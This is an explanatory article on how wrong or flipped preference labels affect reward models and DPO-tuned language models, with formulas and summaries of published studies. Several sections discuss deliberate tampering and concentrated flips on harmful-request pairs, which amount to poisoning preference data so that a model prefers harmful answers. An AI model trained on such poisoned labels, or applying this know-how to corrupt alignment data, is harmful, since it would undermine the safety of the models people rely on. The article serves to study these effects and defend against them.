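# What wrong preference labels do to a language model's alignment and to its benchmark scores

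## What is a preference label, and what counts as a wrong one?

A large language model first learns by predicting text from a very large body of writing. This gives it knowledge and fluency, but no particular tendency to answer questions helpfully or refuse dangerous requests. Developers add those behaviors afterwards, in a stage usually called alignment or preference tuning, by training the model on preference pairs. Each pair holds a prompt and two answers, and a preference label marks one answer as chosen and the other as rejected. The labels come from paid annotators, users, or other AI models.

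Some preference labels are wrong, for example because an annotator clicked the wrong response, a script swapped two columns, or someone tampered with the file. If one label in ten is wrong, the model might become less helpful, honest or safe, and its scores on tests of knowledge and skill might or might not reveal the problem. Researchers have tested this by reversing labels on purpose, but their results are easy to misread without knowing how a label affects a model and what "wrong" means.

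### From the annotator to the model

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) includes a pair of answers from the public dataset MultiPref to a prompt asking for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One answer says that physical discipline is not acceptable, and the other starts listing ways to do it. If an annotator picks the first, that choice is the preference label. In the usual notation, $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the chosen answer (the winner) and $y_l$ is the rejected one (the loser).

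A single ranking can produce many preference labels. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that about 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time for OpenAI's InstructGPT models. Each ranking gave one label for every possible pair of answers. Nine answers make 36 pairs, so a contractor who mistakenly ranked nine answers in reverse order would reverse 36 labels.

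From here the pair can take either of two routes. The older one goes through a reward model, a separate network that gives any answer a score $r(x,y)$. Scores and labels meet in the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left side is the chance that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. The sigmoid $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50 percent, a lead of one point gives 73 percent and a lead of two points gives 88 percent. Only the difference matters, so adding the same amount to both scores does not change the probability.

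Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded labels as probable as possible, which means minimizing the loss $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over all pairs. If the reward model already scores the answer against hitting pets two points higher, a correct label gives a loss of 0.13 and a reversed label gives 2.13. Training on the reversed label reduces that loss by narrowing the gap between the two scores or reversing their order.

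In the reinforcement learning step that follows, the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (for InstructGPT, proximal policy optimization, or PPO) shifts the language model towards answers with high scores. A penalty, $\beta$ times the KL divergence, grows as the model's output probabilities drift from those it started with. The pet label affects the language model in this step only through how it changed the reward model.

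Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. For any reward function, the best possible solution to that penalized problem has a known form, and turning the form around expresses the reward through the language model itself: $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Since Bradley-Terry uses only differences between two answers to the same prompt, the extra term cancels. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimization, or DPO, which training averages over all pairs:

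$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]\big), \qquad h(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, gives to answer $y$. The reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, so $h(y)$ is how much training has changed the log-probability of $y$. The constant $\beta$ is the same as in the penalty, and a larger value keeps the model closer to the copy. The quantity inside the sigmoid is the reward margin, which starts at zero and grows as the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

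A wrong label swaps $h(y_w)$ and $h(y_l)$, so training makes the list of ways to hit a pet more likely and the objection to it less likely. Rafailov and colleagues also derived each pair's weight in the gradient, which is proportional to the sigmoid of the negative margin. At the start, every pair has weight one half, whether its label is right or wrong. Later, the pairs that the model ranks opposite to their labels get the largest weights, and these tend to include pairs whose reversed labels contradict the rest of the data.

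### What makes a label wrong

Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, call a label incorrect when the rejected answer is actually better. Nobody can observe this directly, so a second judge has to estimate it. Yeh and Li compare several judges, including GPT-4o scoring both answers and a vote of six public reward models, where either a majority or all six must score the rejected answer higher for the label to count as wrong. The number of "wrong" labels in a dataset therefore depends partly on which judge is used.

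The pet question is in the paper because annotators split on it. Zhang and colleagues sorted samples of such splits by cause, allowing more than one cause per pair. Disagreement over length played a part in 38 percent of the cases from MultiPref and 44 percent of those from HelpSteer2, another public dataset. Factual errors and broken output in the answers, which some annotators miss and others mind less, played a part in 14 and 24 percent. Most of the rest involved formatting, taste, unclear prompts, or how a model should refuse. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) counts a label as an annotation error if it results from carelessness, a misread instruction or a faulty interface, but not if it reflects a real difference in judgment. This distinction seems right, though label files rarely record the reasons.

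Some pairs have no better answer. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) treats every label as clean, flipped or a tie, where a tie means that the recorded preference carries too little information to train on. Reversing the label on a tie does no more harm than keeping it.

Even a conscientious annotator will sometimes pick the worse answer when the two are close. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if the better answer's true score is one point higher, 27 percent of labels go to the weaker answer. If it is five points higher, under one percent do. Plain slips are different because they are just as likely on an easy pair as on a hard one.

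A label's meaning also depends on the question the annotator answered. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the AI company Anthropic asked crowdworkers to choose the more helpful answer in ordinary conversations, but the more *harmful* one when they were trying to provoke bad behavior. Both kinds of label were correct for the question asked. But a developer who forgot to invert the harmful choices before training would teach the model to prefer the more harmful answer in 42,000 of the base dataset's 86,000 comparisons.

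The flip rate, the share of preference labels that are reversed and so favor the wrong answer, doesn't show where the reversals fall. With random flips, every pair has the same chance $p$ of reversal, whatever its content. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) defines label noise this way. With concentrated flips, the chance depends on the pair. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) covers the general case by giving each prompt and its two answers their own flipping probability, and *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tests random and "feature-dependent" flips as separate conditions. In a dataset of 10,000 pairs, of which 1,000 concern harmful requests, 800 reversals give a flip rate of 8 percent wherever they fall. They leave about 92 percent of the labels on harmful requests intact if they are spread at random, but only 20 percent if they all fall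 on those requests.

### How often judges disagree

A careful second judge would reverse some of the labels in a preference dataset even if no one had tampered with it. The share they would reverse is the natural disagreement. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) collected published rates in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* and put the usual range at 20 to 40 percent.

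Gao and colleagues' figure for human judges, 19 to 37 percent, comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), in which 58 people compared chatbots' answers to a set of 80 questions called MT-Bench. (Gao and colleagues call them crowd workers, but most were graduate students, picked as experts.) Two judges agreed 81 percent of the time when only clear votes counted, and 63 percent of the time when a tie counted as a third verdict. Guessing would give 50 and 33 percent. The judges therefore disagreed 19 or 37 percent of the time, depending on how ties were treated. Ties also explain most of the disagreement in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024). Trained in-house annotators and outside annotators gave the same verdict on 70 percent of 209 pairs and opposite verdicts on only 4.5 percent, while on the remaining pairs one group saw a tie.

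Other projects report similar rates of agreement. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time, and a separate group who had produced no training data agreed 77.3 percent of the time. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63 percent of the time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites 77 percent agreement between researchers and labelers in an early summarization project that kept in close touch with its labelers. In *AlpacaFarm* (2023), one person matched the majority of three others 66 percent of the time. Experts disagree too. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 experts judged 5,651 pairs of long research reports, with three experts per pair. Two experts on the same pair agreed 71.4 percent of the time, with more agreement on law than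 on the arts.

Zhang and colleagues report that 39 percent of MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs show diverging preferences. The two percentages aren't quite comparable, because a pair counts as diverging if any of its several annotators disagreed with the others, and having more annotators makes that more likely.

Raw agreement also includes agreement by chance. *Rating Roulette* (2025) finds 82.7 percent raw agreement between human judges on MT-Bench, but a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.478, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

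Some of the disagreement comes from annotators contradicting themselves. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked ten participants to repeat their comparisons after three days, and they preferred the same answer in 68 percent of 75 cases. The figure was 73.9 percent where they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6 percent where they had called it "slightly better", which is not far above the 50 percent expected by chance. The sample is small, but *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found similar inconsistency in the PRISM dataset, where the median annotator gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of the similar prompts they scored. Annotators may also fail to notice when their choices are reversed. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), they missed 91 percent of secretly swapped choices.

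### Adding flips to labels that already contain errors

When researchers reverse labels in a real dataset, they inevitably reverse some that were wrong to begin with, and so repair them. Let $e$ be the natural rate of wrong labels and $p$ the share that the researchers flip at random. A label ends up wrong if it was wrong and nobody touched it, or if it was right and someone flipped it:

$$e(1-p) + (1-e)p = e + p - 2ep$$

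If 250 of 1,000 labels are wrong, flipping 100 at random will correct about 25 wrong labels and spoil about 75 right ones. That leaves about 300 wrong labels, or 30 percent, rather than the 35 percent you would get by adding the 10 percent flipped to the 25 percent already wrong.

| Natural rate | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped | 50% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
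| 10% | 18% | 26% | 34% | 42% | 50% |
| 25% | 30% | 35% | 40% | 45% | 50% |
| 40% | 42% | 44% | 46% | 48% | 50% |

Studies that flip the same share of labels can end up with different error rates, depending on how many labels were wrong to begin with. Gao and colleagues label every pair with a "gold" reward model, whose scores define the correct label, so their starting error rate is zero and flipping 30 percent of labels makes 30 percent wrong. Shen and colleagues flip labels in existing public datasets. If a quarter of those labels were already wrong, flipping 30 percent would make 40 percent wrong. But the flips would do less additional harm there, because each percentage point of labels flipped would add only half a point of error.

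The formula holds only if the flips are independent of the existing errors. In the example, the total error rate would be 35 percent if all 100 flips hit correct labels and 15 percent if they all hit wrong ones. If flips are concentrated in certain kinds of pairs, the calculation only makes sense within each kind.

If two judges each err independently at rate $e$, they disagree on $2e(1-e)$ of the pairs, which is the formula above with $p = e$. The published disagreement rates of 20 to 40 percent then correspond to an error rate of only about 11 to 28 percent per judge. These numbers are rough because the calculation generously assumes that every pair has a right answer and that hard pairs don't make both judges err together. Still, when neither judge is an authority, a 30 percent disagreement rate probably means that fewer than 30 percent of the labels are wrong.

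It is also easy to confuse flipping a label with replacing it with a random one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) assumed a 10 percent chance that the human answers uniformly at random, because people make slips even when one option is much better. A random answer to a two-way question is right half the time, so 10 percent random answers amount to 5 percent flips. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives the general formula. If a share $q$ of answers is random, the chance of preferring the first option becomes $(1-q)P + q/2$, where $P$ is the chance without the lapses.

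If 25 percent of a dataset's labels are already wrong, replacing a random 10 percent of all labels with random ones raises the error rate to 27.5 percent, while flipping them raises it to 30 percent. The difference is larger when every label is changed. Random replacement then removes all information about which answer is better, but flipping every label in a clean dataset preserves that information, because flipping them again recovers the original labels.

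Shen and colleagues point out that the well-known results showing that image classifiers tolerate a great deal of label noise came from replacing labels at random among many classes. With ten classes, nine in ten random labels are wrong, but they are spread across nine different wrong classes. A wrong preference label always favors the one opposite answer, so the noise levels that image classifiers tolerate do not apply directly to preference labels.

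### Four things that studies measure

Reports that wrong labels "hurt performance" can refer to four different measurements, and they need not move together.

Pairwise accuracy is how often a model scores the chosen answer above the rejected one on pairs kept out of training. It measures only this ordering, not what the language model writes. The labels on these pairs usually contain natural errors too. A model that orders 90 percent of pairs correctly will score only 70 percent if a random quarter of the labels are wrong ($0.9 \times 0.75 + 0.1 \times 0.25$). The paper on the research reports above uses the experts' 71.4 percent agreement as a practical ceiling, and its model reached 65.7 percent.

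A win rate is how often a judge prefers one model's answers to those of a comparison model. Its meaning depends on the comparison model. Gao and colleagues use the model before preference tuning, so 50 percent means that the tuning brought no net improvement. One experiment in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* uses a model trained with DPO on clean labels, so 50 percent there means that the noise did no net harm.

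Alignment measures test harmlessness, honesty or helpfulness more specifically. TruthfulQA, for example, tests whether a model gives true answers, and RealToxicityPrompts tests for toxic text. A judge's preference is a poor substitute for these tests. InstructGPT's labelers prioritized helpfulness when they produced training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. Anthropic told its crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, but they still often preferred answers with broken web links, so a model could win more comparisons by inventing more links.

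Capability benchmarks such as MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems) have checkable answers and involve no preferences. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* reports MMLU scores alongside scores on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades a model's answers out of ten. Training the small model LLaMA-7B on about 3,000 good conversations raised its MT-Bench score from 2.74 to 5.95 and its MMLU score from 35.2 to 37.3. The larger LLaMA-13B, without such training, scored 47.0 on MMLU and 2.61 on MT-Bench. The trained LLaMA-7B learned by imitating conversations, not from preference pairs, so the case is only an analogy, but it shows that the way a model answers can change a great deal while its score on a capability benchmark hardly changes.

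## Why can training find the right preference among partly wrong labels?

Suppose 100 careful annotators compare the same two answers and 90 prefer the first. A faulty script then reverses 20 percent of the labels at random. About 18 of the 90 votes for the first answer switch to the second, and about 2 of the 10 votes for the second switch to the first. The count is now about 74 to 26, so the better answer is still well ahead, though its lead is much smaller.

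A reward model or a DPO run usually gets only one label per pair, so it has to combine the evidence from many similar pairs. The arithmetic for 100 labels on one pair still applies if the flips are random, the data are plentiful and the model gives similar pairs similar margins. If any of these conditions fails, wrong labels can do much more harm than you would expect from the flip rate.

### How random flips shrink the margin

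Let $P$ be the chance that an annotator prefers a given answer, and $f$ the flip rate. A recorded label favors that answer either because the annotator preferred it and the label stayed as it was, or because the annotator preferred the other one and the label flipped:

$$P_{\text{obs}} = (1-f)P + f(1-P) = f + (1-2f)P$$

Subtracting one half from both sides shows what happens to the lead:

$$P_{\text{obs}} - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2f)\left(P - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

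When $f$ is below one half, the factor $1-2f$ is positive and the better answer is still more likely to be labeled as preferred. At exactly one half, both answers in every pair are equally likely to get that label, and above one half the worse answer is more likely to get it.

What the model learns is a margin, which under the Bradley-Terry model is the log-odds of the observed chance. In the example, $P$ is 0.9 and $f$ is 0.2, so the observed chance is 0.74 and the log-odds fall from 2.20 to 1.05. The margin roughly halves and the ranking survives. Other pairs lose more or less than half:

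| True chance of preferring the better answer | Margin with no flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.52 | 1.05 | 0.32 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.11 | 1.35 | 0.40 |

Flips reduce the margin most on clear-cut pairs, because they limit how large it can get. With 20 percent flips, even an answer that every annotator prefers wins only 80 percent of the labels, and the log-odds of 80 percent are 1.39. The gradient weights from the previous section give the same limit. At a margin of 2, a reversed label has weight 0.88 and a correct one 0.12, so one reversed label outweighs seven correct ones. There are only four correct labels for each reversed one, so the margin falls. It settles at 1.39, where the weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and four correct labels balance one reversed label.

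A smaller margin matters even if every ranking is still right. In DPO with $\beta = 0.1$, a margin of 2.20 means that training has widened the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities by 22, and a margin of 1.05 means 10.5. For close pairs, random flips have about the same effect as training on clean labels with $\beta$ divided by $1-2f$, so flipping 20 percent of the labels is like raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.17. The model stays closer to where it started but still moves towards the right preference.

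*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* explains this geometrically with a simple linear model, in which the learned preference is an arrow in the space of answer features. The arrow's direction determines which answers the model prefers, and its length determines how strongly. If the features are spread evenly in all directions, randomly flipped labels shorten the arrow without changing its direction.

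### What the flips cost in data

When fewer than half the labels are flipped at random, the preferred answer still leads on average, but by less. Any one dataset gives only an estimate of that lead, and a smaller lead is harder to tell from chance. If 60 percent of annotators prefer an answer, about 100 labels are enough to put its share two standard errors above an even split. With 20 percent of labels flipped, the expected share falls to 56 percent, and the same confidence takes about 280 labels. With 40 percent flipped, the share falls to 52 percent, and it takes about 2,500.

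These numbers follow from a general rule. When a fraction $f$ of labels is flipped, each label on a near-even pair carries $(1-2f)^2$ times as much information about the margin as a clean label. To learn the margin equally well, a developer therefore needs about 1.6 times as many pairs at 10 percent flips, 2.8 times at 20 percent, 6.3 times at 30 percent and 25 times at 40 percent. The increase is larger for clear-cut pairs, and at 20 percent flips, estimating the margin of a pair with $P = 0.9$ takes about 5.9 times as many labels.

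Natural errors also increase the number of pairs needed. If a share $e$ of the labels was already wrong and someone flips a further share $p$ at random, the lead shrinks to $(1-2e)(1-2p)$ times its size with clean labels. A dataset with 25 percent natural errors already needs four times as many pairs as a clean one, and flipping another 20 percent raises that to about 11 times.

The same factor, $1-2f$, appears in research on privacy, where people flip labels on purpose. Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, study randomized response, which reverses each label with a known probability $f$ so that nobody can be sure what an annotator chose. For linear models trained with a loss that corrects for the known flip rate, they prove that the part of the error due to these flips is at most proportional to $1/\big((1-2f)\sqrt{n}\big)$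 for $n$ pairs. If $1-2f$ halves, the same guarantee therefore requires four times as many pairs.

They also tuned GPT2-large, a small and old model, on 1,697 invented financial questions, each with a low-risk answer marked as chosen and a high-risk one as rejected. With about 38 percent of the labels flipped, the model trained with ordinary DPO beat the model it started from in 60.4 percent of comparisons. With 47.5 percent flipped, it still won 55.4 percent. This is about the easiest case one could design, because all the labels concern a single preference, the one for safer choices. A real dataset has to teach many preferences, with far fewer labels for each.

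Knowing the flip rate doesn't recover the information lost to wrong labels. In simulations, *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* fitted a linear preference model to data with 10 to 40 percent of labels randomly flipped. Correcting the loss for the flip rate reduced the overall relative error from 0.63 to 0.41, but the error in direction stayed at 0.38, compared with 0.15 for a fit to the true labels. The correction restored the length of the fitted preference vector, but only more data or better labels could have improved its direction.

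### What Im and Li prove about DPO-type training

The reasoning so far concerns the best fit to the data, but actual training runs stop after a limited number of steps, long before they reach it. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, analyze such limited training for DPO and two related methods: IPO, which replaces DPO's log-sigmoid loss with a squared loss, and SLiC, which replaces it with a hinge loss.

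The proof assumes a setting much simpler than a real dataset. Each prompt is a point on a sphere in the model's internal representation, and the points form two clusters of equal size. Every answer is a single token. One token is right for the first cluster and another for the second, and each label is flipped independently with probability $f$. The proof covers only the model's last layer, and only early in training, before the boundary between the two clusters has turned far from its initial direction.

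That initial direction depends on the difference between two averages, one over the prompts labeled with the first token and one over those labeled with the second. Random flips put some points into the wrong average. This shortens the difference by a factor of $1-2f$ but doesn't turn it systematically. Sampling error does turn it, by an amount that shrinks as the number of pairs $N$ grows. The theorem says that if

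$$f \le \frac{1}{2} - O\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right)$$

then, with high probability, the model misorders at most a share $c\,\exp\left(-\frac{d\gamma^2}{5(2+\gamma)}\right)$ of new pairs. Here $\gamma$ measures how tight the clusters are, $d$ is the dimension of the representation and $c$ is a constant. With tight, well-separated clusters and enough data, the error stays close to zero until the flip rate comes near one half. With looser clusters, $N$ has to grow at least as fast as $1/\big(\gamma^2(1-2f)^2\big)$, apart from logarithmic factors, which is the data cost from above again. Im and Li also prove that the expected error is exactly one half at $f = \frac{1}{2}$ and that the curve is nearly straight just before that point.

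The guarantee is too loose to certify any real dataset. The formal version requires the cluster centers to be more than 157 degrees apart, but it also caps that angle at a value that grows very slowly with $N$. Both conditions can hold only if $\ln N$ is above 24, which means more than 26 billion pairs. The theorem is better read as an explanation of the curve's shape that still has to be checked by experiment.

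The experiments show that shape. Im and Li first trained a linear model on artificial clusters, with 200 to 2,000 points and 100 runs per setting. Accuracy on tight clusters hardly fell at low flip rates, then dropped as the rate approached one half. It dropped at much lower flip rates when the clusters were loose or the samples were small.

They then tuned all the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B for two epochs (passes over the data) on statements from Anthropic's collection of model-written evaluations, reversing between 0 and 50 percent of the labels. One set of statements concerned a desire to remove safety precautions, and the other a willingness to make "acausal trades", meaning deals with parties one can never contact. The model's representations separated the two sides much more clearly for acausal trades, where their averages were 18.3 units apart, than for safety precautions, where they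 were 5.1 apart. As predicted, accuracy on acausal trades held up to a higher share of reversed labels, while accuracy on safety precautions soon began to decline roughly linearly.

The number of flipped labels that training can tolerate depends on the model as well as the topic. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was already instruction-tuned, separated both topics better than the base model and tolerated more flips. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B separated them less well and tolerated fewer. Im and Li suggest that developers measure this separation before training and choose a robust loss if it is low.

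These results support the theory under conditions where it is most likely to hold. The answers were at most six tokens long, and Im and Li chose this collection because it is cleaner than Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, which they estimate already contains 25 to 30 percent noise. They also measured pairwise accuracy, not the quality of the answers the model writes.

### When the model memorizes wrong labels

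The margin shrinks because the model fits correct and reversed labels on similar pairs together. A large network can instead use details that distinguish one pair from another to fit each label separately. If each pair has only one label, the loss on that pair keeps falling as the margin grows in favor of the response labeled as preferred. A model trained on the same reversed label enough times can therefore learn to rank that pair wrongly with great confidence, even if it ranks similar pairs correctly.

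*Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) found that networks trained on arithmetic tasks with some wrong answers initially fitted the wrong labels faster than the clean ones, and the gap was larger when fewer labels were wrong. A likely reason is that each wrong label can have a larger gradient than a clean one. This contradicts the common assumption that a short training run is safe because networks learn the general pattern first and the errors later. The result may not carry over to preference tuning, which is a different task and uses small batches, whereas each update in these experiments used the whole dataset.

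*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) tracked the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model through five epochs of DPO on Anthropic's preference data. Before the model began to overfit, DPO rarely changed which answer in a pair the model ranked higher. Fewer than 10 percent of the pairs that the model had ranked against their labels changed to match them, and the loss fell mostly because the model widened its margins on pairs it already ranked as labeled. If this also holds for reversed labels, a short run will seldom overturn a ranking that the model already had right. It will also seldom fix a wrong ranking, even if the labels are correct.

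Evidence is mixed on how many times a reward model can safely go through its training data. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on its language model, describes a "catastrophic collapse in performance" when its reward models went through the same data a second time. Cohere's developers switched to one pass over about 4 million lower-quality pairs, relabeled by several reward models, followed by a second stage on about 350,000 better ones. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), reward models trained for five epochs on far smaller datasets showed no large fall in accuracy on held-out pairs. The projects differed in many ways, and it's hard to tell which difference mattered, so developers would do well to test the number of passes on their own data.

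Reward models memorize more than the odd or mislabeled pairs. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) measured how much a reward model's result on a pair depends on whether it was trained on that pair. The models mostly memorized easy pairs, where the answers differed greatly in quality, and shortcuts specific to the dataset, such as which model had written an answer. Shortcuts could make wrong labels more harmful. If the reversed labels happen to favor one model's style, a reward model that learns to prefer that style can also misjudge pairs that were labeled correctly.

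Stopping early is the obvious remedy, but it's hard to know when to stop. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) found that the DPO checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out pairs did not have the best win rate. Wrong labels in the held-out set make its loss an even less reliable guide. If 20 percent of the labels are flipped, the held-out loss for a pair with $P = 0.9$ is lowest at a margin of 1.05 instead of the true 2.20, so a model that had learned the true margin would have a higher loss.

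### When the flip rate depends on the pair

Im and Li suggest that their theorem would still apply if each pair had its own chance of being flipped, with the average chance replacing $f$. That is reasonable if the chances are unrelated to what the pairs contain, but otherwise the average can be badly misleading.

Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) worked this out for binary classification in general in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*. The formula for the observed chance still holds, but with a separate flip rate $f(x)$ for each kind of case $x$. If $f(x)$ is below one half everywhere, the best classifier for the noisy labels is also the best for the clean ones. The one-half limit therefore applies within each group of similar pairs, not to the dataset as a whole. In the previous section's example, the flip rate was 8 percent overall but 80 percent on harmful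 requests. A safe answer that 90 percent of annotators prefer would win only 26 percent of the labels there, and adding more pairs with the same flaw would only make the model more confident in the wrong answer.

Even when every group's flip rate is below one half, wrong labels can affect some groups more than others. Menon and colleagues show that a classifier's excess error on clean labels is at most $1/(1-2f_{\max})$ times its excess error on the noisy ones, where $f_{\max}$ is the highest flip rate in any group. That factor is 1.7 if the worst group has 20 percent flips, 5 at 40 percent and 50 at 49 percent. Margins also shrink more in groups with higher flip rates. If one topic has 10 percent flips and another 40 percent, two equally clear preferences with $P = 0.9$ end up with margins of 1.52 and 0.32, so the model ranks both correctly but learns the second much more weakly.

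Label errors can depend on a pair's content in some ways without doing much harm. Annotators make more mistakes on close pairs, and Menon and colleagues prove that noise that increases as cases get closer can, under some further conditions, preserve the whole order from least to most likely. Im and Li get almost the same guarantee when labels become less certain as the two answers get closer. The dangerous errors depend on some other feature of the pair, such as its topic or the source of an answer.

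The one-half limit also assumes a model flexible enough to treat different groups differently. Menon and colleagues cite a 2008 result by Long and Servedio, who constructed datasets on which a linear classifier trained with a standard convex loss does no better than guessing when some labels are flipped, even if the flips are spread evenly. When the flips are uneven, an inflexible model can also spread one group's errors to others. In the simulations from *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, tying the flips to a feature unrelated to the true preference raised the direction error of the ordinary fit from 0.38 to 0.59, at the same flip rates. Correcting for the overall flip rate left the error at 0.59. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports that standard methods that assume content-independent noise were also poorly suited to real reward models.

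Deliberate tampering is the extreme case. Zhou and colleagues let an adversary inspect the dataset and set a share $\alpha$ of the labels at will. This adds a term to their error bound that doesn't shrink as the dataset grows. The term is proportional to $\alpha$ if the data cover every direction in the feature space well, and to $\sqrt{\alpha}$ otherwise. More data can therefore make up for random flips, but in this analysis it can't make up for deliberate tampering.

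The permanent term is $1/(1-2f)$ times larger when the adversary tampers with the labels after the privacy step's random flips, rather than before. This is because the corrected loss scales labels up to undo the random flips, which also scales up any later tampering. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) find in *SquareχPO* that the order still matters for models that aren't linear.

The GPT2-large experiment is consistent with this but is only weak evidence for it. With 38 percent of labels flipped for privacy and 10 percent corrupted, the win rate was 58.6 percent when corruption came last and 64.4 percent when it came first. But the "adversary" chose its labels at random, and by the procedure described, about 44 percent of labels ended up reversed when corruption came last, compared with 40 percent when it came first. The extra flips might explain the whole gap in win rate.

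A developer who has only the noisy labels cannot rule out that most of the labels in a group are flipped. Labels that favor an answer 26 percent of the time might come from a group with no flips, where 26 percent of annotators really prefer it, or from a group with 80 percent flips, where 90 percent do. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (Im and Grigas, 2023) proves a general version of this for classification. Without clean samples or strong assumptions about the data, the worst-case error of any method is at least proportional to the average noise rate, however many noisy labels it has.

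## How far do helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty fall as more labels are flipped at random?

In theory, random flips do little harm when they are rare and a lot of harm as the flip rate nears one half. Experiments on helpfulness roughly match this pattern. The evidence on harmlessness is less direct, because it comes from reward models or from language models that researchers didn't compare with a model trained on clean labels. There is very little evidence on honesty.

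### Helpfulness as the noise rate rises

By 2024, developers routinely tuned models on preference labels with natural disagreement rates of 20 percent or more. They generally assumed that fewer errors meant a better model, but they didn't know how much better. Gao and colleagues tested noise rates from 5 to 50 percent to measure the effect.

Their gold reward model, which supplied the correct labels, had 11 billion parameters and was trained on the original human preferences. The language model they tuned was T5-Large, which has 770 million parameters. Its two tasks were summarizing Reddit posts and replying helpfully in conversations from Anthropic's dataset. For each prompt it generated eight answers, which the researchers grouped at random into four pairs. They labeled the pairs using the gold model's scores, flipped a chosen share of the labels, and tuned the language model with DPO.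 They then used the gold model to compare the tuned model's answers with those it gave before tuning.

The labels went wrong in three ways. The first was a random flip. In the second, the chance of an error followed the Bradley-Terry formula, with the score difference divided by a "temperature", so most errors fell on pairs with similar scores. For the summaries, a temperature of 0.4 made 10 percent of labels wrong, and a temperature of 8 made 45 percent wrong. An answer that scores one point higher is labeled the better one 92 percent of the time at the lower temperature and 53 percent at the higher one. The third added random errors to the gold scores, to imitate a reward model that has learned the preference imperfectly.

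Below a noise rate of 30 percent, ten more points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40 percent, ten more points could lower it by 20 to 30 points. The tuned model still won more than half of its comparisons at 45 percent noise, but fewer than half at 50 percent.

Part of that bend arises because a win rate counts an answer barely better than the old one the same as one that is far better, so the model loses few wins at first as its improvement shrinks. Suppose that a model tuned on clean labels wins 95 percent of comparisons, that the score differences follow a bell curve, and that the average improvement shrinks in proportion to $1-2f$, as the lead in the labels does. The win rate would then be about 91 percent with 10 percent flips, 84 with 20, 74 with 30, 63 with 40 and 50 with 50. Each additional 10 percent of flips lowers the win rate by more than the one before,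 from 4 points at first to 13 at the end.

The measured curve falls faster than that at high noise rates, so another problem probably contributes. When correct labels barely outnumber wrong ones, sampling error makes up more of what the model learns, and arbitrary changes to a model usually make its answers worse. That would also explain why tuning on labels with no information lowered the win rate below 50 percent.

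The noise rates on this curve include every wrong label, so a developer using the curve has to count natural errors as well as any flipped labels.

The three kinds of noise did similar harm at the same rate. This is a little surprising, because mistakes on close pairs ought to matter less than mistakes on clear ones. At high rates the three kinds are hard to tell apart, because a temperature of 8 makes the label on nearly every pair random. At lower rates their effects may differ by too little for five to ten repetitions to detect.

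Gao and colleagues also tried some remedies. Raising $\beta$, which keeps the model closer to its starting point, generally didn't help and sometimes made results worse. That makes sense if random flips already act like a higher $\beta$. Increasing dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training to discourage memorization, made results significantly worse. Filtering out pairs with low-confidence labels worked better, but only for some types of noise.

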